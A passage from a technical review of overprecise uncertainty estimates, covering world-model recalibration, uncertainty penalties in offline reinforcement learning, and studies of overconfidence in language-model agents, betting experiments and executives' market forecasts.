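Malik and colleagues also tested recalibration on an exploration problem. At each turn, an agent sees some information, chooses among several actions and receives a reward. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward, so an agent that is too sure of a low estimate for the best action may never try it. The table gives average total rewards over ten trials.

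| Dataset | Original | Recalibrated | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Artificial, beta | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

Recalibration made no real difference on the artificial data, which fitted the algorithm's assumption that rewards depend linearly on the information. It helped on the four real datasets, where that assumption can fail, though the gain on the Mushroom data is uncertain because results there varied widely. Even the recalibrated agent fell far short of the best possible reward, since a linear model still describes a nonlinear problem poorly after its forecast probabilities are corrected.

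Recalibration can narrow a forecast as well as widen it. Malik and colleagues also applied it to an ensemble like the one in PETS. In early trials with the cart and pendulum, the recalibrated forecasts were narrower and more accurate, whereas inflating the variance would have widened them. On the half-cheetah, the recalibrated agent needed about half as much data as the original.

### When the planner changes its behaviour

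Malik and colleagues prove that a world model gives the correct average value for a policy if the model is calibrated for the situations and actions that policy produces. Calibration on records of an old policy doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a car skids on 10% of slow turns and 60% of fast ones. Its previous driver took 80% of turns slowly, so the car skidded on 20% of turns overall. A world model that ignores speed and predicts a 20% risk for every turn is perfectly calibrated on that driver's records. Because the model predicts the same risk at any speed, a planner that uses it takes every turn fast to save time. The car then skids on 60% of turns instead of the predicted 20%.

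The planner has exploited a model that passed its calibration test. Malik and colleagues' agent reduces this risk by collecting new data and recalibrating after each round of planning. However, it learns about the fast turns only after taking some, so the correction might come too late if a skid could destroy the car.

### Nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how often a model can mislead a planner in this way. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The driving model ranks fast turns above slow ones. If the harm from skids outweighs the time saved, slow turns are actually better and the model is exploitable.

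The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly despite its errors, or unless either the model or the real world gives every policy the same value. A set is large enough if the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions slightly in every direction. The result therefore applies even if the agent considers only policies close to the best one, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation.

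The proof compares how a small change to a policy affects the policy's value in the model and in reality. Unless the two values always rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. If the directions always match, the paper shows that all policies must rank the same in the model as in reality.

The theorem covers every kind of model error, not only forecasts that are too narrow. A model whose spread is too wide, or whose spread is right but average is wrong, can be just as exploitable. Some narrow models are harmless because they rank every policy correctly. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will choose a badly overrated policy, or that the mistake will be large.

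The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a disagreement only if the model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No such disagreement is possible if the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

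The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where the agent multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. If ε is 1 and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the safe horizon to only 101 steps.

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). The chance that the imagined and real paths have separated grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and each separation can affect all the later rewards. The possible loss therefore grows with the square of the horizon, which is why the rule uses a square root. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't directly cover a robot with continuous movements.

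A short horizon can also keep an agent from accounting for later consequences. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead stop an imagined path when the ensemble's predictions differ too much, or when too many small errors have built up along it. The agent can then plan further ahead in familiar situations. In one application, a small unicycle robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race from its own driving data. After 11 minutes of real driving, it substantially outperformed a conventional controller that also planned ahead. Another application trained a safety filter to keep an agent away from predicted failures and from situations where the model's predictions were uncertain. The filter reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, though it doesn't strictly guarantee safety.

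## Experiments with penalties for model uncertainty

An agent that can try its plans in the real environment soon discovers where its world model is wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded data and can't run new trials, so nothing corrects an overrated plan before the agent carries it out. This makes the offline setting the hardest test for a planner that underestimates variance. The usual remedy is a form of pessimism in which the planner loses reward for going where its world model is uncertain.

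### Two kinds of penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced a method that subtracts a penalty at every imagined step. The agent trains seven neural networks on the recorded data and keeps the five that best predict records it has set aside. Each network forecasts the next state and reward as a normal distribution. Starting from a recorded state, the agent chooses an action, picks one of the five networks at random and draws the next state from its forecast. It usually repeats this for one or five steps, then improves its policy using 95% imagined and 5% real steps. In each imagined step, it replaces the predicted reward r with

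$$\tilde r=r-\lambda u$$

where u is the world model's uncertainty about that action in that state, and λ sets how heavily the uncertainty counts.

In theory, u should be at least as large as the model's error. Nobody can check this without knowing the real environment, so Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any of the seven networks predicted. This measures the predicted spread of outcomes, not the disagreement between networks. Later accounts often describe it differently. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that MOPO-style methods typically penalise disagreement.

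*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard threshold instead. Its agent compares the predictions of four networks and treats an action as unknown if any two differ by more than the threshold. An unknown action sends the imagined agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a low reward forever. A MOPO agent may still cross an uncertain region if the reward beyond it is large enough, but a MOReL agent's imagined episode effectively ends at the first unknown step.

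### What the penalties achieved

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. Its 12 main datasets combine three robots with four kinds of data, from random movements to a mixture that includes expert runs. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. Planning without a penalty averaged 23.5 over the 12 datasets, slightly less than the 25.1 from simply copying the recorded actions. MOPO averaged 36.7 and beat the unpenalised planner on 11 of the 12 datasets. MOReL averaged 64.4, but on a later version of the benchmark with better recorded runs.

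A separate test removed only the penalty from MOPO. Two of the test's tasks required the robot to do something that the robot in the recorded data had never been rewarded for.

| Task | Best recorded run | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah runs | – | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 |
| Walker walks | – | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 |
| Half-cheetah jumps, using data on running | 1,809 | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 |
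| Ant runs at a 30° angle, using data on running straight | 2,312 | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 |

The penalty made no difference to the running half-cheetah, but it was decisive in the last two tasks, where the agent had to leave the familiar data to do well. The penalty couldn't make up for missing data, however. When the ant had to run at 60°, MOPO scored 841, less than half the score of the best recorded run, and at 90° its score was negative.

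In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, the unpenalised planner at first learned policies about as good as those of earlier offline methods. On three of the four robots, its performance in the real environment then fell sharply after a few hundred more rounds of optimising the policy in the world model. This is the expected result of model exploitation, since more optimisation found more of the model's errors. With the HALT state, performance rose almost steadily, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never went far above its value in the real environment.

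These scores are now historical, but the methods are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to real robots and penalises only epistemic uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain it. For example, in the original results on a dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs of a one-legged hopper, copying scored 111.9, planning without a penalty 56.0 and MOPO 23.7.

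Poor settings may explain much of that failure. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of penalty on the same hopper data but raised λ from 1 to 39 and lengthened the imagined paths from 5 steps to 43. The score rose to 105.8. Yu and colleagues had pointed out that λ should be larger if u underestimates the true error, so the result is consistent with overprecise networks. However, Lu and colleagues changed several settings at once.

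### What pessimism guarantees

The theory behind MOPO gives a simple guarantee. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, and P(π) the total penalty the agent expects along its imagined path. If u is never smaller than the model's error, the policy that the agent chooses satisfies

$$V(\text{chosen})\ge V(\pi)-2P(\pi)$$

for every policy π. The proof has three steps. The penalised value of the chosen policy is at most its true value, because the penalty covers the model's error. The agent chose this policy because no other has a higher penalised value. And the penalised value of any other policy π is at most 2P(π) below its true value, since the model may underrate π by up to P(π) and the agent then subtracts P(π) as well.

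*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proved that pessimism can work without assuming that the data cover every action well. The agent's loss then depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, because the penalty keeps the agent from choosing bad policies that have little data and look good by luck. For a class of problems with linear structure, the paper also proved that no other method has a much better worst case. But the penalty has to be a valid bound on the error with high probability, and an overprecise agent lacks such a bound.

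Suppose an agent has tried one plan 100 times and nine others once each, and the result of each trial has a standard deviation of 1. The familiar plan has a true average value of 0.5, and the others have a true average value of 0. The table shows how often the agent wrongly picks one of the nine. The shrinking agent assumes that the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

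| Rule for choosing | Wrong choices at k = 1 | Wrong choices at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average result | 96% | 96% |
| Average result minus two standard errors | 9% | 53% |
| Average result shrunk towards the mean | 12% | 78% |

An agent that averages over its uncertainty, with no special aversion to bad cases, will shrink its estimates. With the right spread, shrinking works almost as well as pessimism in this example, so an agent doesn't always need to be pessimistic to avoid unfamiliar plans that look good by luck. But shrinking requires a reasonable starting assumption about the plans, and here a k of 0.5 weakens it more than it weakens the penalty. This is because shrinking depends on the believed variance, which falls to a quarter, while the penalty depends on the believed standard deviation, which only halves.

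Neutral and optimistic rules can also have a good worst case. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) examines agents that use a fixed record to choose one option, after adding a multiple of their uncertainty to each option's estimated value or subtracting it. It proves that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions can all be minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that their worst results over all possible problems are nearly as good as any rule can achieve. A pessimist does worst when an option it has rarely seen tried is excellent. If one of the nine plans in the example were really worth 2, the pessimist would choose it less than 40% of the time, while an agent that takes the highest average would choose it about 70% of the time.

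The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the data include good behaviour. In a related result, Kidambi and colleagues show that the most a MOReL agent can lose, given unlimited data and perfect planning, depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. If the agent multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay and the best policy enters that region after 100 steps, the agent could lose up to 37% of the range between the best and worst imaginable values. If the best policy enters it after 500 steps, the limit is 0.7%. They also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

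### When the penalty itself is overprecise

If every u is half its proper size, the designer can correct the error by doubling λ. Uneven errors are harder to fix. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 10 and a typical model error of 2, while a novel one has a predicted reward of 14 and a typical error of 8. With λ = 1 and accurate values of u, the penalised rewards are 8 and 6, so the agent picks the familiar action. If the world model instead assigns both actions a u of 2, the agent picks the novel one whatever λ is.

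An ensemble can make this mistake when its networks are wrong in the same way. Suppose each network's error has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from a gap in their shared training data, such as having no examples of icy roads. The networks' disagreement reflects only the remaining 1, so k = 0.5. Adding more networks trained on the same data doesn't expose the shared error.

Lu and colleagues measured how well various penalties track the model's true error. In one test, they trained networks on one dataset and checked their predictions on data from other policies. In a harder test, they first trained policies without a penalty and selected those whose value the model most overestimated. They then replayed these policies' imagined steps in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the penalty ranks all the errors correctly and about 0 if it is uninformative.

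| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other data | Half-cheetah, overrated policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, overrated policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Predicted spread and disagreement combined | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One network's forecast compared with the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

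The first three penalties are informative, but on the half-cheetah they work worst on the policies that exploit the model, where the agent most needs them. This decline doesn't occur on the hopper. A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that a penalty is large enough, because halving every u leaves the order unchanged.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties could identify the 1% of imagined steps with the largest errors. The better penalties ranked a step with a large error above an ordinary one more than 90% of the time, but their average precision was only 0.20–0.27, so most of the steps they flagged would typically be false alarms. A planner that stopped at every flagged step would give up many good plans.

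The penalties were worse at detecting how far a step lay from the recorded data. This isn't always a fault, because a model can predict some unfamiliar situations correctly, and an agent that avoids every unfamiliar situation loses the benefit of having a model. Lu and colleagues also found that errors often came in brief spikes and didn't necessarily grow along an imagined path, which helps explain why longer paths worked well with heavier penalties.

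All these tests used deterministic simulators, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Any spread the networks predict there reflects what they haven't learned. In an environment with real randomness, MOPO's penalty would also apply to actions whose outcome probabilities the agent knows exactly. An agent that maximizes average reward has no reason to avoid an action just because its outcome is random.

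### Stopping early and keeping a distance

Frauenknecht and colleagues stop imagined paths in uncertain regions. They justify this with a bound on how much a model can overestimate a policy's performance. The bound depends on the length of the path and on the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it. To reduce that error, they also combine the networks' forecasts, giving more weight to those with less predicted spread.

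*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its version of ending imagined paths early is equivalent to planning with a HALT state whose reward is zero. Whether this is pessimistic depends on the other rewards. If a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away, an imagined path that ends in an uncertain region after five steps loses only five points. The agent would seek out uncertain regions unless the designer gave HALT a low enough reward.

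In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested explicit safety margins. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazards, and an episode ended at the first contact. The world model predicted the distance to the nearest hazard. The planner subtracted a margin from this distance and allowed the remainder to shrink by at most 5% per step.

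On the easier of two courses, widening the margin from 0 to 0.5 m reduced the share of episodes ending in contact from 57% to 7%. The average return, which measured progress towards the goals, peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On a more crowded course, the contact rate fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, but rose to 43% at 0.5 m. With the widest margin, the planner could find no acceptable plan near its current one on 26% of steps, and it had no fallback. Too wide a margin can therefore make contact more likely as well as reduce progress.

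Younger also examined whether stronger optimisation leads to more model exploitation. The main planner improved a sampled plan by following the model's gradients, which show how small changes to each action affect the predicted result. Two other planners only drew many random plans and refined the best. All three planners overestimated their returns by about 2, which is more than the robot earned in a typical episode on either course. Part of this optimism was deliberate, since the model learned to predict the value of better-than-average actions. The gradient-based planner was no more optimistic than the others, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that following gradients makes exploitation worse. However, a gradient-based planner that didn't start from a sampled plan ended 58% of episodes in contact, compared with 21% for the main planner.

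In most failures, the world model had already predicted danger. When the margin was at least 0.1 m, 93–98% of each planner's contacts came within ten steps of a plan that broke the safety rule in the model. A wider forecast would have added little in these cases. The robot needed a fallback, such as braking, for when the model predicted that its plan was unsafe.

### Learning about the places a cautious agent avoids

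Pessimism keeps an agent where its data are good, so an agent that can collect new data learns least about the places it understands least. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to act like an expert. The agent continues to act in the simulated environment while it learns, so it isn't offline.

The agent has two policies that share a world model. The main policy loses reward for uncertainty, while a second policy, the explorer, gains reward for it, but only in places from which the main policy could recover. To judge this, the agent simulates the main policy taking over where the explorer stops and checks whether that policy soon behaves like the expert again. In a typical episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150 steps in short bursts. After training, the agent uses only the main policy.

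Chen and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. Success rose from 41% to 100% in a maze and from 30% to 70% at closing a tap. When the researchers delayed the agent's actions, the new method did better on seven of eight tasks and equally well on the eighth. Some other results were worse, including a fall from 75% to 70% at pressing a handle. Each method had only three training runs. When the explorer sought uncertainty without considering recovery, later performance fell, most clearly in the maze and in a walking task. But the agent judges recovery with the same world model it is trying to improve. If that model is overprecise, the agent could wrongly predict that it can return from a place where it will get stuck.

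In driving, even an experiment that looks recoverable may be too dangerous. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. A planner that stays close to recorded driving can hardly improve on it, but one that departs further from it tends to choose manoeuvres that its model overrates. Records of competent driving contain few crashes, so they can't correct these errors.

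Qu and colleagues therefore use weaker drivers and scripted disturbances to cause failures in simulation. An expert system labels each situation with what the driver should have done, and the world model learns what the mistakes lead to. The planner then subtracts a limited penalty for the predicted risk of a collision and continues to learn from its own driving. It completed 95% of the route on average in the driving simulator CARLA, more than any method they compared it with. Adding examples of failure addresses the cause of the error more directly than penalising uncertainty, but it covers only the kinds of failure that the simulator can produce.

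### Mistakes that nobody can reset

A simulated robot that falls over starts again unharmed, which makes the experiments practical but hides the harm that exploring can do. For example, Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on simulated HIV treatment, where it scored 13,485 on average. The best recorded treatment scored 15,986, and an agent that could experiment freely on the simulated patients scored 25,716, with no deduction for the patients it treated badly while learning.

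Even the supposedly offline agents benefited from trials in the simulator. Yu and colleagues tried several values of λ and several path lengths on each dataset and reported the settings that performed best there. Lu and colleagues also tuned their settings to each dataset to get their best results. A hospital or a car maker would have to choose λ before seeing how the policy performs, and the hopper results show how much can depend on that choice. Lu and colleagues' most realistic test used the same penalty target on all 12 datasets and adjusted λ automatically. It scored 49.0, well above the 34.2 they obtained with MOPO's original settings but well below the 65.2 they reached by tuning each dataset separately.

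Average scores give little information about rare disasters. Younger ran 30 episodes for each setting, and 30 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The guarantee for MOReL assumes that no real outcome is worse than the reward in HALT. If an action could cause harm beyond that limit, an agent might accept a small chance of that harm in a region it classifies as known, and neither the penalty nor the benchmark score would reflect the full loss.

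## Tests of confidence in language-model agents

Researchers can ask a language model how sure it is, whereas they have to infer a simulated robot's uncertainty from its world model. They have asked models that write software, shop online, forecast the news and price shares, and the answers are usually too confident. It is much less clear whether this overconfidence makes the models act recklessly, because few experiments measure both a model's confidence and the choices that follow from it.

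### Agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change about 100 lines of code on average. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. Some agents made their estimate before the work began, others partway through, and others after reviewing the finished solution. One group of reviewers only judged whether the solution was correct, while another had to look for bugs first.

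| Model | Tasks solved | Overestimate before the work | Overestimate after a review | Overestimate after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points |

Gemini's reviewers predicted 77% success when the true rate was 22%. Before the work began, its average prediction was 99%.

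Hunting for bugs reduced the overestimate by 13–15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug hunter noticed that a later step would discard the new data and gave it 25%, and the fix did fail. But most solutions failed, so a reviewer could improve its calibration by lowering every estimate, without learning anything about the individual solutions. GPT's bug hunters did roughly this, lowering their estimates by 12 points for solutions that failed and 11 for those that worked. Gemini's lowered theirs by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance.

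Claude's doubts during the work were no more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate, but it fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself after every step and found the opposite trend, with Claude Sonnet models becoming more overconfident as they worked. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither trend is a general rule.

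A second model's opinion may not help if the models share blind spots, as did the ensemble's networks, which all lacked examples of icy roads. Before the work began, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a solution would pass, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

Models can also be biased towards their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions with four options, for which a model's confidence should add up to 100%. When the researchers presented each answer as the model's own, the average total was 198–315%, depending on how they measured confidence. The total was still 135–243% when they presented the answer as the user's, so models' bias towards their own answers can't fully explain the overconfidence.

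An agent that is too sure of itself may also fail to ask for help, like the robot in the off-switch game. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this with shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed, such as a product's colour. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the task is difficult or the request is vague, and only a vague request is a reason to ask the user a question. Matsnev therefore had agents rate the two separately and ask for clarification when they rated the request vague enough. On the household tasks, this raised a combined score for asking when necessary and not asking otherwise by 73%, averaged over five models.

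The improvement still depended on the agent noticing that a detail was missing. With this method, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in only about 10% of the shopping tasks that lacked a detail, while GLM-4.7 asked in 83%. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident in every set of tasks. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

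Training can reduce this error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its confidence c that it would eventually complete the task. The main reward for this was

$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

where Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, for example, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 90% earns 0.43.

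On household tasks, training reduced the agent's calibration error from 42 percentage points to below 12, without making it worse at the tasks. The agent mostly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Its confidence would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to start a task than when to give up.

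All these tests record only success or failure, so they show overconfidence but can't isolate too narrow a spread.

### Intervals that miss the answer

Questions with numerical answers are more informative about spread. A researcher can ask the model for ranges that it is 90% sure contain the answers, then measure coverage, the share of ranges that do.

Epstein and colleagues gave models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and found that the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Coverage hardly changed when the researchers asked for more certainty. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the annual silver shortage. The models could search news articles published up to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January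 2026. None of the models reached 90% coverage. The last column below gives the k that each result would imply if the errors were normal and averaged zero.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Coverage | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, estimation puzzles | 90% | 63% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, estimation puzzles | 95% | 59% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini, estimation puzzles | 99% | 64% | 0.36 |
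| Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasts (highest coverage) | 90% | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4, forecasts | 90% | 75.3% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, forecasts (lowest coverage) | 90% | 61.5% | 0.53 |

An investor with k = 0.76, the best of these results, would still stake about 1.7 times the right amount and lose about half the achievable growth.

The three results for GPT-4o-mini don't fit a single k. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, without the tails, so asking for 99% instead of 90% widens its interval only a little. Some of the missing uncertainty was still present in the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to different answers. Coverage rose to 85–90% when they built intervals from those probabilities instead of asking the model for a range. They also widened the stated intervals based on how far earlier ones had missed, a form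 of variance inflation that brought coverage close to the stated level.

Low coverage can also come from bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts had fairly wide ranges, but only 68% of them contained the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all the models gave wider ranges when their central estimates were less accurate, so the width of the ranges partly reflected how hard the questions were. Coverage was worst for very large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

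A test of life expectancy in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the spread. The researchers told models a person's sex and current age. The models guessed the person's age at death and gave the chance that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, achieved 54.2%, so their central estimates were close to the best possible.

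These five models, which included GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also well calibrated on average, with a stated confidence of 53.5%. Six ordinary chat models were right 52.8% of the time, but their stated confidence was 66.5%. Overprecision is therefore not universal among language models, although the five reasoning models may have done well partly because their training data included life tables.

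The average also hides two opposite errors. Over all 11 models, the stated chance of being within one year was too high, at 34.2% against a true chance of 9.6%. The stated chance of being within 20 years was too low, at 80.5% against 92.0%. The models changed their confidence too little as the task became easier, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. Multiplying every believed standard deviation by the same factor wouldn't correct this, because a distribution whose only fault was being too narrow around the right centre would have made both stated chances too high.

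### Does confidence lead to riskier choices?

In one of the most direct tests, Barkan and colleagues offered models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

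The models' choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. Each model tended to accept contracts above some level of confidence and decline those below it, and all of them were somewhat averse to risk. But they overestimated their chances, so they accepted too many contracts and failed them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose.

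This suggests that overconfidence leads agents to take bad risks, but the experiment measured confidence without altering it. The instructions also told models to decline contracts when they weren't confident, and each model stated its confidence just before its decision, which may have led it to make the two consistent. Confidence also didn't explain all of the decisions, since Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell sharply while its stated chances of success fell only a little. It became more careful mostly by requiring a higher chance of success before accepting.

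*Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) altered confidence in an experiment on nine models with downloadable weights. The models read news about companies in the Nasdaq-100 index, predicted whether each share would rise or fall, and stated a confidence C. The stake was proportional to 2C − 1, Kelly's fraction for an even-money bet. The models were right only about 51% of the time. At a confidence of 51%, 2C − 1 is 0.02, but if a model states 75%, it is 0.5, and the stake is 25 times as large.

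The researchers replaced each stated confidence with an estimate of how often the model had been right in 2021 when it stated that level. With the rest of the system unchanged, the average volatility of the portfolios in 2022–2023 fell from 9.8% to 3.3%. Changing the confidence changed the risk only because the formula used it to set the stakes, which the models never chose themselves.

Singh and Rezaeimanesh then rescaled the stakes in both systems to target a volatility of 5%. The corrected system earned 9.2 percentage points a year more after a deduction for risk. However, 9.0 of those points came from higher average returns and only 0.2 from smaller fluctuations, so the gain isn't evidence that overconfidence had made the portfolios too volatile. Both systems overshot the target, with combined portfolio volatilities of 8.8% and 7.8%. A controller that adjusted the stakes about once a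 month to bring volatility back towards the target made up for much of the forecast error, as feedback did with the thermostat. With the controller, the advantage of corrected confidence shrank to 1.6 points, which could be chance.

Language models that choose their own stakes often choose badly, but overconfidence is not always the reason. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model had five attempts to build a statistical forecasting model and increase its starting money. All five lost money on average, with mean losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 attempts ended in ruin.

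The agents lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'. An agent without an advantage should bet almost nothing, and the rules allowed bets of a penny. One GPT-5.4 agent worked this out and switched to penny bets. Others increased their losses by sizing their bets poorly. In seven attempts, the agent wrote code for Kelly's formula but never used it when betting. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

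The agents showed overprecision most clearly when betting on newly promoted teams, for which they had little recent data. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent noticed that its apparent advantage on one such team was implausible, but followed its statistical model anyway. An agent using GLM-5 recognised that its data contained no matches for Luton Town and stopped betting on that club, but continued to bet freely on the other two promoted teams. These agents favoured unfamiliar bets because they trusted noisy estimates too much, as in the example of familiar and novel plans. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points to the same danger in bets based on language models' forecasts. Kelly's formula treats the whole difference between the forecast and the market price as a real advantage, so it can produce stakes that are far too large when the forecast is poor.

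Some reckless betting seems to have a cause other than overprecision. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played a gambling game with either a fixed bet of $10 or a bet of their choice from $5 to $100. Each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games with fixed bets, but in 5–72% when it could choose. After a single loss, the share of their money that models bet rose by 58% when they chose the amount and by 10% when it was fixed. A fixed bet becomes a larger share after a loss because less money is left. A gambler who is too sure of the odds would hardly react to one loss, so the 58% increase suggests another cause, such as a tendency to chase losses learned from the training data.

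None of these betting experiments varies the spread of a forecast with its average held fixed and then lets the model choose its stake, so the causal link from narrow forecasts to oversized bets by language models remains almost untested. A direct test could keep the average return the same in every trial but set the standard deviation at 10% in some and 20% in others. By the stake formula, the model should invest four times as much in the 10% trials. If it invests about the same in both, widening its forecasts won't make its bets safer.

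## Surveys, trading records and case reports

Chief financial officers help decide how much their companies invest and borrow, and some also forecast the stock market in surveys. Researchers can use these surveys to check whether executives with narrower forecast ranges run companies that take more risk. Trading records and accounts of famous failures cover larger stakes, but they rarely include what the decision-maker expected beforehand.

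### How narrow executives' forecasts are

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports a quarterly survey of American finance executives that ran from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives gave the return they expected from the S&P 500 over the next year, a low figure they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time, but it did so in about 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

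| Surveys | Average error (actual minus expected return) | Return below the range | Return inside the range | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1% | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | +2.8% | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Half of surveys with lower expected volatility | −0.8% | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Half of surveys with higher expected volatility | −5.2% | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

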